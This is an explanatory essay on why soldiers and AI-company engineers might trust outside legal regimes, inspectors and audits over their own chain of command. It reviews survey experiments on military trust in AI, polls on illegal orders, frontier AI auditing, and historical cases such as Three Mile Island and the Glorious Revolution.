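# Why operators might trust external legal regimes over their own chain of command for AI

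## What does it mean for an operator to trust an outside legal regime?

People who work with AI systems in armies and AI companies answer to superiors. Most also work under rules their superiors did not write, such as the treaties that limit how wars are fought, and some want an outsider to check that their own side follows those rules. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes one such person, an anonymous senior American officer who took part in an October 2023 survey experiment on military trust in AI at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officer trusted American regulation and oversight, but thought that "it's important for international oversight to ensure compliance to international laws".

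The officer wanted an outside check despite professing trust in their own government. American overseers might hold an AI system to American law, but the officer wanted someone to hold it to international law. The officer's view matters because the US military draws its generals and admirals from the students at these colleges.

The remark also combines three things. "International laws" are rules, "oversight" means people who check compliance, and "ensure" suggests a power to enforce the rules. A regime can have any one of these without the others, so an operator can value the rules without endorsing the inspectors or the court.

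### Operators and their superiors

An operator is a person close to the use of an AI system who runs, fields, tests or approves it. The chain of command is the line of superiors whose orders or approvals the operator works under. Being an operator does not depend on rank. For example, a colonel who approves an AI planning tool for a headquarters is an operator, and is also part of the chain of command for everyone below.

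*Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) gives the military example of a drone operator ordered to fire a missile at a boat because the people aboard allegedly smuggle drugs. The order may begin with the president or the defense secretary, and superiors add detail as they pass it down to the operator. If software on the drone picked out the boats, the chain of command would stay the same.

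At an AI company, the chain of command is the management line. An engineer on the safety team who tests a new model and signs off on its release is an operator, and the managers who set the release date are among the engineer's superiors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes internal pressure on such teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. An engineer who refuses can lose their job, while a soldier who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command commits a crime.

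### Standard, reviewer and enforcement

An outside standard is a rule that the organisation neither wrote nor can change on its own. A treaty counts even for a state that helped negotiate it, because that state cannot change the text without the other parties' agreement. An outside reviewer is a person or body outside the chain of command that checks whether the organisation meets a standard. Outside enforcement is the power of a court, regulator or treaty body to impose consequences for a breach.

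For soldiers, the main outside standard is international humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict. It limits how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it. *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders* (Colangelo, 2018) sets out its central requirements. Forces must distinguish combatants from civilians and use only the force that a military purpose needs. They must not cause unnecessary suffering or launch an attack that they expect to do civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. *The Law of Armed Conflict (International Humanitarian Law)* counts some 58 multilateral treaties on IHL, including the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977. IHL also includes customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. A study for the International Committee of the Red Cross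 (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, identified 161 customary rules.

Although IHL is an outside standard, it can reach operators through their own government's interpretation. In their joint field manual, the U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps (2019) call it "the standard that we train to". American troops therefore learn international law from their superiors, as their government reads it, and that reading can change. On July 31, 2023, the Department of Defense declared that troops have a legal duty to presume that people and objects in a conflict area are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) describes this as a mistaken reversal of the department's earlier position. The department announced the new duty by updating its own manual, and no state had to amend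 a treaty.

### What the law asks of a soldier who receives an order

American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders. Failure to do so is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and under Article 90, wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer can bring the death penalty in time of war. The Orders Project's handbook for lawyers, *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), reproduces both articles and the Defense Department's rule on refusing orders. Under that rule, service members must refuse "clearly illegal" orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors. But they need not screen their orders for doubtful points of law, and they may presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary.

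Writers disagree about how far American law supports the duty to refuse unlawful orders. Carpenter and Santoso (2025), in *Just follow orders or obey the law*, cite Article 92 and the military's trial manual as requiring troops to disobey them. Maurer reads the military code more narrowly, and the wording of Article 92 supports him. The code punishes disobedience of lawful orders but contains no offence of failing to disobey an unlawful one. However, a court can still try a soldier for a crime committed under orders.

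At that trial, "I was following orders" is a poor defence. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, allowed it only as a ground for a lighter sentence. The ICRC's *Command responsibility* (2002), a lesson for military instructors, teaches that superior orders are no defence to a war crime. Article 33 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient. Under it, an order can excuse a defendant only if the defendant was legally bound to obey it, the defendant did not know that it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. An American court-martial applies a similar test. The defence fails if the accused knew that the order was unlawful, or if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would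 have known.

Colangelo, following the legal scholar Mark Osiel, says an order is not "manifestly" unlawful if a soldier has to exercise judgment about the situation to discover that it is unlawful. Maurer's example of a drone operator shows how many unlawful orders this standard can leave out. Maurer writes that most expert commentators concluded that the American strikes on alleged smugglers' boats in 2025 were illegal, yet nothing in the trial manual's account of lawful orders would have marked an order to fire on such a boat as unlawful. Questions about AI will often require this kind of judgment too. For example, an operator would need test data and judgment to decide whether a targeting system misidentifies people too often for use in a crowded city, and may not have the data or enough time.

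Superiors can also be criminally liable. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes without having ordered them. ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* lists the elements: the superior had authority over the offender, knew or should have known of the crime, could have prevented it, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Courts require effective control but not formal rank. The doctrine also covers civilian superiors, though the Rome Statute sets a stricter standard for them. They must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

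So IHL gives the soldier an outside standard and, at least in principle, outside enforcement afterwards, but almost no outside review at the moment of decision. In its lesson, the ICRC tells commanders who doubt a mission's legality to seek clarification "through the chain of command". Under US Army doctrine, which Maurer quotes, soldiers with complex questions go to legal counsel, and for most of them that means a judge advocate, a military lawyer. Judge advocates have their own professional duties, but they serve inside the organisation. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the most senior ones in the Army and the Air Force, claiming they would be "roadblocks".

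### Frontier models and audits

AI companies have nearly the reverse problem. Outside reviewers already examine some of their systems, and the standard is the weak part.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best that anyone has built. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the leaders. A frontier AI audit is an outside reviewer's assessment of a leading developer's models, safeguards or safety claims. Brundage and colleagues use the term only for assessments in which auditors have deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish. Such auditors would check whether particular claims are true, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and would measure the company's systems and practices against its stated policies, applicable regulations and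 industry best practice.

A company's stated policies are not an outside standard, because the company wrote them and can rewrite them. An auditor's finding that a developer has kept its own safety policy is useful, but it offers little to an engineer who thinks the policy is too lax. In Brundage and colleagues' account, auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them, and an audit cannot create either by itself.

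The table compares a voluntary AI audit with three older regimes. One of these is the Article 36 review, a legal check of new weapons that Additional Protocol I requires of each member state. The entries are simplified because treaties and national laws vary.

| Regime | Outside standard | Outside reviewer | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 weapons review | Yes: IHL and other international law that binds the state | No: the state reviews its own weapon | None for the review itself |
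| Arms control treaty with inspections | Yes: the treaty | Yes: inspectors from a treaty body or another member state | Limited: it depends largely on what other states will do |
| Statutory financial audit | Yes: accounting rules and company law | Yes, though the company usually pays the auditor | Yes: regulators and courts |
| Voluntary AI audit | In part: often the company's own policies | Yes, on terms the company has agreed | None from the audit itself |

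Only the financial audit meets the condition in every column, and even there the auditor has a reason to please the client, who pays the fee. An Article 36 review would only partly satisfy the War College officer. It applies international law, as the officer wished, but the reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon. A voluntary AI audit uses outside auditors, but they may be applying the audited organization's own rules.

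### Trust and legitimacy

Lushenko, borrowing from behavioural economics, defines trust in a technology as the decision to use it because one expects it to perform reliably. The definition also fits legal regimes. Operators trust an inspectorate if they expect it to find violations, and a court if they expect it to hear the case. This trust is calibrated when they rely on a regime as much as its performance warrants. People can overrate a regime as easily as a machine, and a clean report from a narrow audit may reassure a company's staff more than it should.

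Legitimacy is the belief of those affected that a body has the right to set rules or pass judgment. A soldier may grant the International Criminal Court legitimacy by accepting its right to try war criminals, but not trust it, because he expects that no case from the present war will ever reach it. Trust can also exist without legitimacy. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in AI systems before release and that the developers then addressed them. An engineer who knows that record could trust such testers to catch a flaw, yet think they have no right to decide whether the company may release the model.

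Operators can also hold both attitudes toward the chain of command, and respect for an outside rule need not weaken them. Maurer cites a survey of more than 700 American paratroopers in the late 1970s, after the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. The soldiers most committed to the military as an institution were the most likely to favour obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but they opposed obeying orders that were definitely illegal. Loyal soldiers may see the law as one of the things they are loyal to.

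Lushenko's experiment measured only trust, which he defines in a way that expressly excludes legitimacy. Officers rated their trust in an AI system on a five-point scale under different kinds of regulation. A higher rating under international rules would mean that they were more willing to rely on the system, but it would not show whether they accepted an international body's right to judge them or expected such a body to do its job well. The officer's remark seems to be more about legitimacy, since it concerns whose law should apply, not whether foreign inspectors are more competent than American ones. But it is one sentence in a survey, and the officer may have meant both.

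## Do soldiers trust outside rules more than their own government's?

The officer who wanted international oversight was one of nearly 100 who completed Lushenko's survey in October 2023. On average, these officers trusted a military AI system more when it was regulated, but it made almost no difference whether the regulation was American or international. A June 2025 poll of 818 active-duty troops better supports the idea that soldiers prefer international law, but it was about illegal orders, not AI.

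### The War College experiment

Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment, a survey in which respondents judge descriptions with each feature chosen at random. The researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their judgments without asking them to explain their reasoning.

Each officer read that US Army forces in a large war had adopted a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary, a country of similar military strength. The description then varied nine features:

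- where the system operated (on the ground, in the air or in space)
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its autonomy
- how many civilians died
- how many friendly soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- its regulation (none, American or international)
- which other country had adopted it, such as China, France or Israel

Each officer rated their trust in the system in nine scenarios, from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"), which produced more than 800 ratings in total. Lushenko also showed each officer one scenario twice, before and after the main nine, and the two answers agreed 87% of the time, so the officers were paying attention. Some scenarios were odd because the computer drew their features independently. It could, for example, describe a communications relay that killed civilians.

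The published article is about AI in "strategic-level decision-making", such as deliberations during a crisis, but the officers read about a technology that an army had adopted in a war. In 2024 Lushenko presented the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield. He argues that attitudes probably carry over between levels of war, since senior officers have to connect all of them, and he suggests that researchers who disagree repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. For now it seems safer to apply the results only to systems in the field.

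### How much regulation mattered

Lushenko reports two kinds of estimate, one of which is the marginal mean, the average rating of all the scenarios that share a feature. The marginal mean for international regulation averages every rating of an internationally regulated system, whether the system was precise or imprecise, lethal or harmless. It is .67 after Lushenko rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

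Switching from no regulation to international regulation raised officers' trust by .09. This figure is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the rating when one feature switches from a baseline to another level while the other features vary at random. Because the features were randomly assigned, the change can be read as causal. Internationally regulated systems were on average about as precise and as deadly as unregulated ones, so those features cannot explain why officers trusted them more. Lushenko describes the AMCE as a change in the probability of trust, but the officers gave ratings, so "a shift in the average rating" is more exact.

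The original scale has four steps between 1 and 5, so multiplying an effect by four converts it back to that scale. An effect of .09 is about a third of a step. The table lists it with other effects from the experiment.

| Change in the scenario | Effect (0 to 1 scale) | Effect (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| International regulation instead of none | +.09 | +0.36 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +.11 | +0.44 |
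| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +.07 | +0.28 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +.05 | +0.20 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −.09 | −0.36 |
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of 0 to 2 | −.31 | −1.24 |

International regulation mattered about as much to these officers as keeping a human partly in control, and slightly less than a large improvement in precision. Civilian deaths mattered more than three times as much. At the highest level of civilian deaths, the average rating fell to .47, just below the middle of the scale, and the gain from regulation was far too small to offset the drop. One officer commented that they would accept civilian deaths if a system saved at least as many American soldiers, but would distrust one that killed a thousand or more civilians to save a couple of soldiers.

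Officers rated fully autonomous systems lower, most clearly when the systems were meant for strikes. Neither the platform nor which other country had the technology made a difference, even when that country was China or Russia.

### American or international?

The marginal mean for trust was .67 under international regulation and .66 under American regulation (3.68 and 3.64 on the five-point scale), a difference that was not statistically significant. International regulation raised trust by .09 over no regulation, so the mean for unregulated systems must have been about .58, or 3.3 on the five-point scale. American regulation alone therefore brought nearly the whole gain. The experiment shows that officers preferred oversight to no oversight, but not that they preferred foreign oversight to their own country's.

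With so few officers, the study could have missed a small preference. Lushenko gives 95% confidence intervals of .64 to .70 for international regulation and .63 to .69 for American regulation. By a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a 0.13-point advantage for American regulation to a 0.21-point advantage for international regulation. Even the larger advantage is well below the 0.36-point difference between international regulation and none.

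Lushenko predicted that trust would be strongest under international regulation. He counts the prediction as supported and writes that oversight matters "particularly" when it is international. His estimates for international regulation are the highest of the three, but the evidence for ranking it above American regulation is a difference of one hundredth of the scale.

The comparison also differs from one between outsiders and superiors. Officers had to decide for themselves what "American regulation" meant. It could be a law passed by Congress, which is outside the military chain of command, or a directive from the Secretary of Defense, who is near the top of it. No scenario included a commander who vouched for the system, so the experiment could not measure whether officers would trust an outsider's word over a commander's.

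The comparison with no regulation is probably the experiment's best evidence for the broader claim that operators want something beyond the chain of command. In every scenario the US Army had already adopted the technology, so somebody in the chain of command had presumably approved it. Officers still gave higher ratings when the technology was also regulated, which suggests that rules of some kind added to their confidence beyond the army's own decision to field it. But the evidence is indirect, because officers may have taken "no regulation" to mean that the army itself had no rules for the system.

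The scenarios also did not separate an outside standard from an outside reviewer or outside enforcement, and Lushenko did not ask about audits. An officer who read "international regulation" might have pictured a treaty, a team of inspectors or a court.

### The stronger claim in 2024

Before the full results came out, Lushenko described them in stronger terms in a 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point. He wrote that service members trust AI-enhanced technologies when their use "aligns with international law", regardless of the prospects for mission success and of international competition. He supported this with the officer's remark about international oversight. He also wrote that a lack of oversight reduced trust, but he did not say in the text that American regulation had done almost as well as international regulation.

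The experiment in Lushenko's 2024 article varied who regulated the technology, not whether its use was lawful. It therefore could not have shown that international law has a special influence on American officers, although a reader could easily conclude that it did. Under either American or international regulation, a system could comply with international humanitarian law or violate it, and that law binds the United States in both cases.

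Lushenko is franker about the sample in the earlier article, however. He calls it a "convenience sample", meaning that he surveyed people he could reach, and says it does not represent the US military or even the Army and Navy. In the 2026 article, he describes it as representative of the senior officers attending the two colleges. Most respondents were between 36 and 55 and had spent decades in the service. A sergeant who operates a drone may see things differently.

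### Congress and the cadets

Lushenko also examined whether officers' other opinions were associated with their trust in AI. Officers who endorsed congressional approval for the military's use of AI rated the systems .14 higher, or 0.56 points on the five-point scale. This gap is larger than the effect of international regulation, but it is weaker evidence. Lushenko did not randomly assign officers' views on congressional approval, so some other difference between the two groups might explain the gap. The result also meets his 10% threshold for significance but not the 5% that many researchers require. These percentages are the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real association.

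If the association is real, it counts against the idea that officers look abroad because they distrust their own institutions, because Congress is an American institution, even though it is an outside check on the military. Lushenko takes the result as a sign of deference to political authorities, and suggests that approval from those authorities may also shield commanders from blame.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. Nearly 500 cadets completed it, providing more than 4,000 ratings. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Lushenko's 2024 article reports no result on regulation for the cadets. That result would have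 been useful because a sample five times as large as the senior officers' could have detected a much smaller difference between American and international rules.

### The poll on illegal orders

The better evidence that soldiers prefer international law comes from the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which polled 818 active-duty American troops between June 13 and June 30, 2025. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, and Geraldine Santoso described the results in an article published that August. Asia Times republished it with an update in November.

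UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% of respondents understood the duty to disobey illegal orders, and Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) has the figure in its title. The 80% matches what remains after subtracting the 9% who would "obey any order", the 9% who did not know and the 2% who had no comment. It therefore appears to include everyone who thought there was some order they should refuse, however extreme.

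The lab also asked troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words. About a quarter called them "obviously wrong", "obviously criminal" or "obviously unconstitutional", and 8% mentioned immoral orders. Just over 40% gave examples. The most common was harming civilians, which 26% of all respondents named without prompting.

When respondents explained how they would recognise an illegal order, more emphasised international law than American law. Some seemed to expect American law to change for the worse. One wrote, "The new laws will allow it", and another wrote that troops "are not required to obey such laws". These comments are the clearest sign in either survey that some soldiers trust an outside standard over their own government's.

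Carpenter and Santoso do not say how many respondents emphasised each kind of law, so the gap could be one percentage point or twenty. OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), a second-hand account of the lab's topline report, has more figures but none for this comparison. According to that account, respondents frequently cited the Constitution, the Uniform Code of Military Justice and IHL. Two of those three are American, so the result may depend on how the researchers sorted the answers, such as whether they counted a reference to the Constitution as American law or put it in a category of its own.

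It is also unclear what a soldier means by citing international law. A soldier who writes that an order to shoot prisoners would break the Geneva Conventions may be repeating what the army taught. That soldier respects an outside standard but does not necessarily distrust the government. Only the respondents who expected American law to permit what international law forbids were clearly choosing between the two.

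### Reminders and question order

The lab also built two experiments into the poll. In one, it explicitly reminded some troops that shooting civilians violates international law, and their willingness to disobey an order to do so rose by 8 percentage points.

In the other, the lab changed the order of the questions. Of the troops asked straight away about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% said they would obey. Of those who first had to think and write about the duty to disobey unlawful orders, 56% said they would obey.

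Both results suggest that legal rules can affect what soldiers say they would do, but neither compares international law with American law. The lab could have made that comparison by telling one group that shooting civilians violates international law and another that it violates the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Without the second group, the 8-point difference might reflect respect for international law in particular or for law in general. The result from changing the question order is even less specific to international law, because the troops were thinking about unlawful orders of every kind.

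The effects are also modest. If the lab split its 818 respondents into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 7 points. The 8-point effect barely exceeds that, so it is less certain than the 13-point effect. Even after thinking about their duty to disobey, a majority said they would drop the bomb.

That majority is hard to reconcile with the 80% who recognised a duty to disobey. Depending on the act, between a third and a half of the troops were willing to disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb a city with a nuclear weapon. OpenVoiceNews reports similar figures, with 45% calling the shooting of unarmed civilians "obviously unlawful" and 37% saying the same of torturing prisoners. Many soldiers seem to accept the duty in principle but either don't recognise which orders are unlawful or expect to obey them anyway.

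### Who answered, and when

Carpenter and Santoso do not explain how the lab recruited its 818 respondents. For an earlier poll in July and August 2024, the lab worked with the polling company YouGov to survey 750 active-duty troops and veterans and 750 members of the general public, according to the Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024). If the 2025 respondents also came from an online panel, they had signed up to take surveys and may differ from troops who had not. A poll on illegal orders might also attract people who already worry about them.

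The survey's timing could matter as much as its recruitment. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* describes another survey by the lab and YouGov, run from June 9 to June 23, 2025. During those two weeks, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and the share of military-trained Americans who thought the president alone should control the use of nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points.

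The poll on illegal orders overlapped with that survey by more than a week. If opinions about the commander-in-chief could change that much in two weeks, opinions about American law might have been unsettled too. Some respondents mentioned President Trump by name or wrote about deportations, so their faith in international law may have been partly a reaction to one administration. Lushenko surveyed his officers in October 2023, under a different president, and found little difference between American and international regulation. The two surveys used different questions and different respondents, so comparing them does not establish that trust in American rules fell in the meantime.

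### What soldiers say and what they do

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. Conjoint experiments reduce it. In this one, nine features changed at once, so no single rating reveals what the officer was reacting to, and an officer who cared nothing for international rules could give a low rating without showing it. Officers who saw the regulation change between scenarios could still guess that it was supposed to matter. Lushenko also teaches at the Army War College, one of the two places where he recruited officers, though the survey data did not identify them.

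The bias is harder to identify in the Human Security Lab's poll, because soldiers are under pressure to be both obedient and law-abiding. The 69% who said they would bomb a city were evidently not trying to appear law-abiding, though some may have thought obedience was the proper answer. Respondents who are reminded that an act is illegal can infer which answer the researchers consider correct, so part of the 8-point rise could be politeness.

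Neither survey measured conduct. In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question." Lushenko notes that his survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The war college students who took it also had time to weigh nine features of a weapon, and no superior was giving them orders.

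Carpenter and Santoso report that some of the troops who described how they would resist said they would confront their superiors, while others would ask questions, create diversions, go absent without leave or fall "violently ill". None of these involves telling an outside body. A soldier can judge an order by international law and still have no plan to contact anyone who might enforce it. There is a little evidence that some service members do seek outside help. Carpenter and Santoso mention a recent rise in calls to the GI Rights Hotline, which advises service members, but they give no numbers.

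### Officers in other countries

Lushenko cites a study of senior British officers as evidence that his findings hold outside the United States. He says that the officers relied on similar considerations when judging military uses of AI. However, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) examined the use of science or technology to push the human body beyond its normal physical or mental capabilities, rather than military uses of AI.

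In a British study, Miron and colleagues ran nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel. They asked how important and appropriate participants found nine ethical principles, which the researchers had chosen and which included international law, informed consent and privacy. A high rating for international law would show only that participants thought it should count when a military enhances its soldiers, not how they ranked it against national law or what they thought about AI. The study therefore does not replicate Lushenko's experiment.

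A survey by Turunen and Keinonen, *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, is closer in subject. They questioned students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025, and 134 officers responded, 69% of those invited, a good rate for a survey of this kind. The officers considered statements about, for example, whether an advanced AI could run a limited military operation on its own and give orders to soldiers.

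Many of them insisted that a human should make decisions about lethal force and bear responsibility for them. Some would rely on an AI system's picture of the battlefield if the system had passed enough tests, had proved reliable in practice, and they could understand how it worked. But by autumn 2025 most thought the military should use AI as widely as possible, and argued that limits would give the adversary the advantage. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that military necessity guided their attitudes, and that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority".

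The survey also could not show that the officers had little interest in outside rules, although it looks that way. Turunen and Keinonen told them to assume that there were no legal obstacles and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution. Those assumptions may have made the officers more comfortable with AI, in which case outside approval mattered a great deal. Running the survey without the assumptions would help to settle this.

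The Finns often justified military AI by pointing out that Russia uses it, while Lushenko's American officers did not trust a system more when Russia or China also had it. That argument may be more pressing in Finland because it shares a long border with Russia. The questions also differed, and a soldier can think an army needs a weapon without trusting it.

### The public

Surveys of civilians do not show a clear demand for international regulation of military AI either. Lushenko cites a 2023 experiment he co-authored, in which different kinds of regulation did not change American public support for AI. He also cites older research in which Americans preferred drone strikes that complied with international law. People may care whether a strike is lawful but not who regulates the software used in it.

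*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention. That last use had the least support in every country. The American officers reacted similarly to fully autonomous strikes.

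People who saw AI as beneficial to society were the most supportive of its military uses, and people who favoured military force also tended to support them. In the United States and Britain, support was higher among those who trusted the United States to behave responsibly in the world, so Americans who trusted their own country were more accepting of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues also asked respondents how much confidence they had in the international order, but not who should check military AI systems.

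### An experiment with a cockpit view of trust

Most of this research relies on what people say about hypothetical systems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, instead gave people a task and observed whether they took advice. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

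The researchers also told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, and told others that testing and training were still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (.085 against .046). Whether the adviser was a human or a machine hardly mattered to them. Members of the public changed their answers more often overall, but the information about testing made almost no difference (.117 against .114).

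Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' better judgment, though they cannot prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI than the civilians and did the task three years later, when AI tools were far more common. They were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, who earned a little course credit, and no one's life depended on their answers.

This may be the most useful of the military studies for understanding audits. The cadets gave more weight to advice, as measured by changes in their answers, when they had reason to think someone had checked its source. But they were not told who had done the testing, which could have been the manufacturer, the army or an outside laboratory. Adding that detail to the description would show whether cadets care about the difference.

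## Why might someone close to deployment prefer an outside check?

An operator might have at least five reasons to care whether an outsider has checked a system. The outsider's approval may protect the operator from blame. Superiors cannot quietly rewrite an outsider's rules, and the outsider does not share their deadlines. An outsider's procedure may also seem fairer, and an outside ruling may settle a conflict between an order and the operator's conscience. Most of the evidence comes from other settings, including a nuclear power plant and the finances of seventeenth-century England, so applying it to armies and AI companies involves some guesswork.

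### Protection from blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person working most closely with it can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they shut off the backup pumps and made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

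In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Days later the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's system was in control. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so she may have been partly to blame. Still, when Elish wrote about the crash, it was the driver who faced a possible manslaughter charge.

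An operator who foresees this has reason to want an outsider to examine the system before an accident and investigate afterwards. The outsider can record that a screen was misleading or that the operator had too little time to decide, details that superiors may prefer to leave out.

However, outside review does not always help the operator. The president's commission on Three Mile Island found systemic problems at the plant but still concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Certification can even make the operator's position worse. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Under the standards Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that test the autopilot worked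 correctly and only the pilots failed. An auditor who clears an AI model without looking at how people use it could leave a soldier in the same position.

The public does not always blame the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits and headlines were about the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the press covered it. Lushenko also cites research in which people tended to blame the machine for a human-machine team's mistakes. Elish chose a handful of famous accidents and studied public perceptions, not legal liability. Her article does not show how common moral crumple zones are, or whether operators who fear being caught in one seek outside help.

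### Rules that superiors cannot rewrite

Even a strict rule gives an operator little assurance if superiors can relax it when it becomes inconvenient. Economists call a commitment credible if others have good reason to expect the party making it to keep it. In the best-known historical study, *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast asked why people became so much more willing to lend to the English government after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament a central role alongside the Crown.

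The Stuart kings obtained most of their loans under threat and repaid them unpredictably. The Crown borrowed £111,891 in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609.

In principle a king could earn trust by repaying, since a default would cut him off from future loans. North and Weingast explain why this often fails. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that defaulting saves a king £500,000 now, while a good name is worth £100,000 to him in every later year. If he values each year at 90% of the year before, his good name is worth £900,000 to him today, and he repays. If he is losing a war and values each year at only half of the year before, it is worth £100,000, and he defaults. A ruler therefore cares least about his reputation when his survival is at stake, which is also when he most needs money.

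After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented the wealthy. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had become much more confident of repayment.

The same thing can happen with AI. A developer may sincerely intend to keep its safety policy but change its mind when a competitor is about to release a better model, and an army may do the same with its limits on autonomous strikes when it starts to lose. An operator needs the rule most at those moments. This supports an outside standard, though not necessarily a foreign one. Parliament was as English as the king, but it counted as an outside check because he could not change the terms alone. If the War College officers took American regulation to mean rules made by Congress, that may be why it raised their trust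 almost as much as international regulation did.

Historians dispute how much 1688 changed. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports critics' objections that the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution, and that interest rates on government debt did not improve sharply after it. It responds by identifying a different set of constitutional reforms. The comparison with operators is also loose, because lenders could withhold their money if they distrusted the new government, but soldiers usually cannot refuse to serve with a weapon they distrust.

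### Distance from the organisation's incentives

Even if superiors leave a rule unchanged, they may misjudge whether a system meets it, because delay could lose them money or a battle. At Three Mile Island a pipe had been clogging for weeks, but the managers chose not to shut down the reactor. According to Elish, they also had workers cut corners when testing the valves and recording the results, to save time and money. Two days before the accident, someone left valves closed after a test, which cut off the backup cooling water. A worker who doubted the procedure would have had to complain to the people who had chosen it. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem for safety teams at AI companies, where managers want to launch on schedule.

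An outside reviewer loses nothing when the reactor stops. But the plant already had an outside reviewer, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One of the commission's officials thought that valve maintenance at nuclear plants was under-regulated. After the accident, Elish writes, the commission and the plant's managers both hid the extent of the damage from the public. A regulator can come to share the interests of the industry it regulates, and an auditor's fees can influence its judgment.

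Insiders and outsiders can also disagree when nobody is under pressure. In *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, Luban (2013) describes military lawyers as starting from military necessity and assuming that the law must accommodate it, and humanitarian lawyers as starting from human dignity and human rights. The two groups therefore systematically disagree about what particular laws of war mean. An honest military lawyer with no fear for her career might approve a targeting system that an equally honest humanitarian lawyer would reject.

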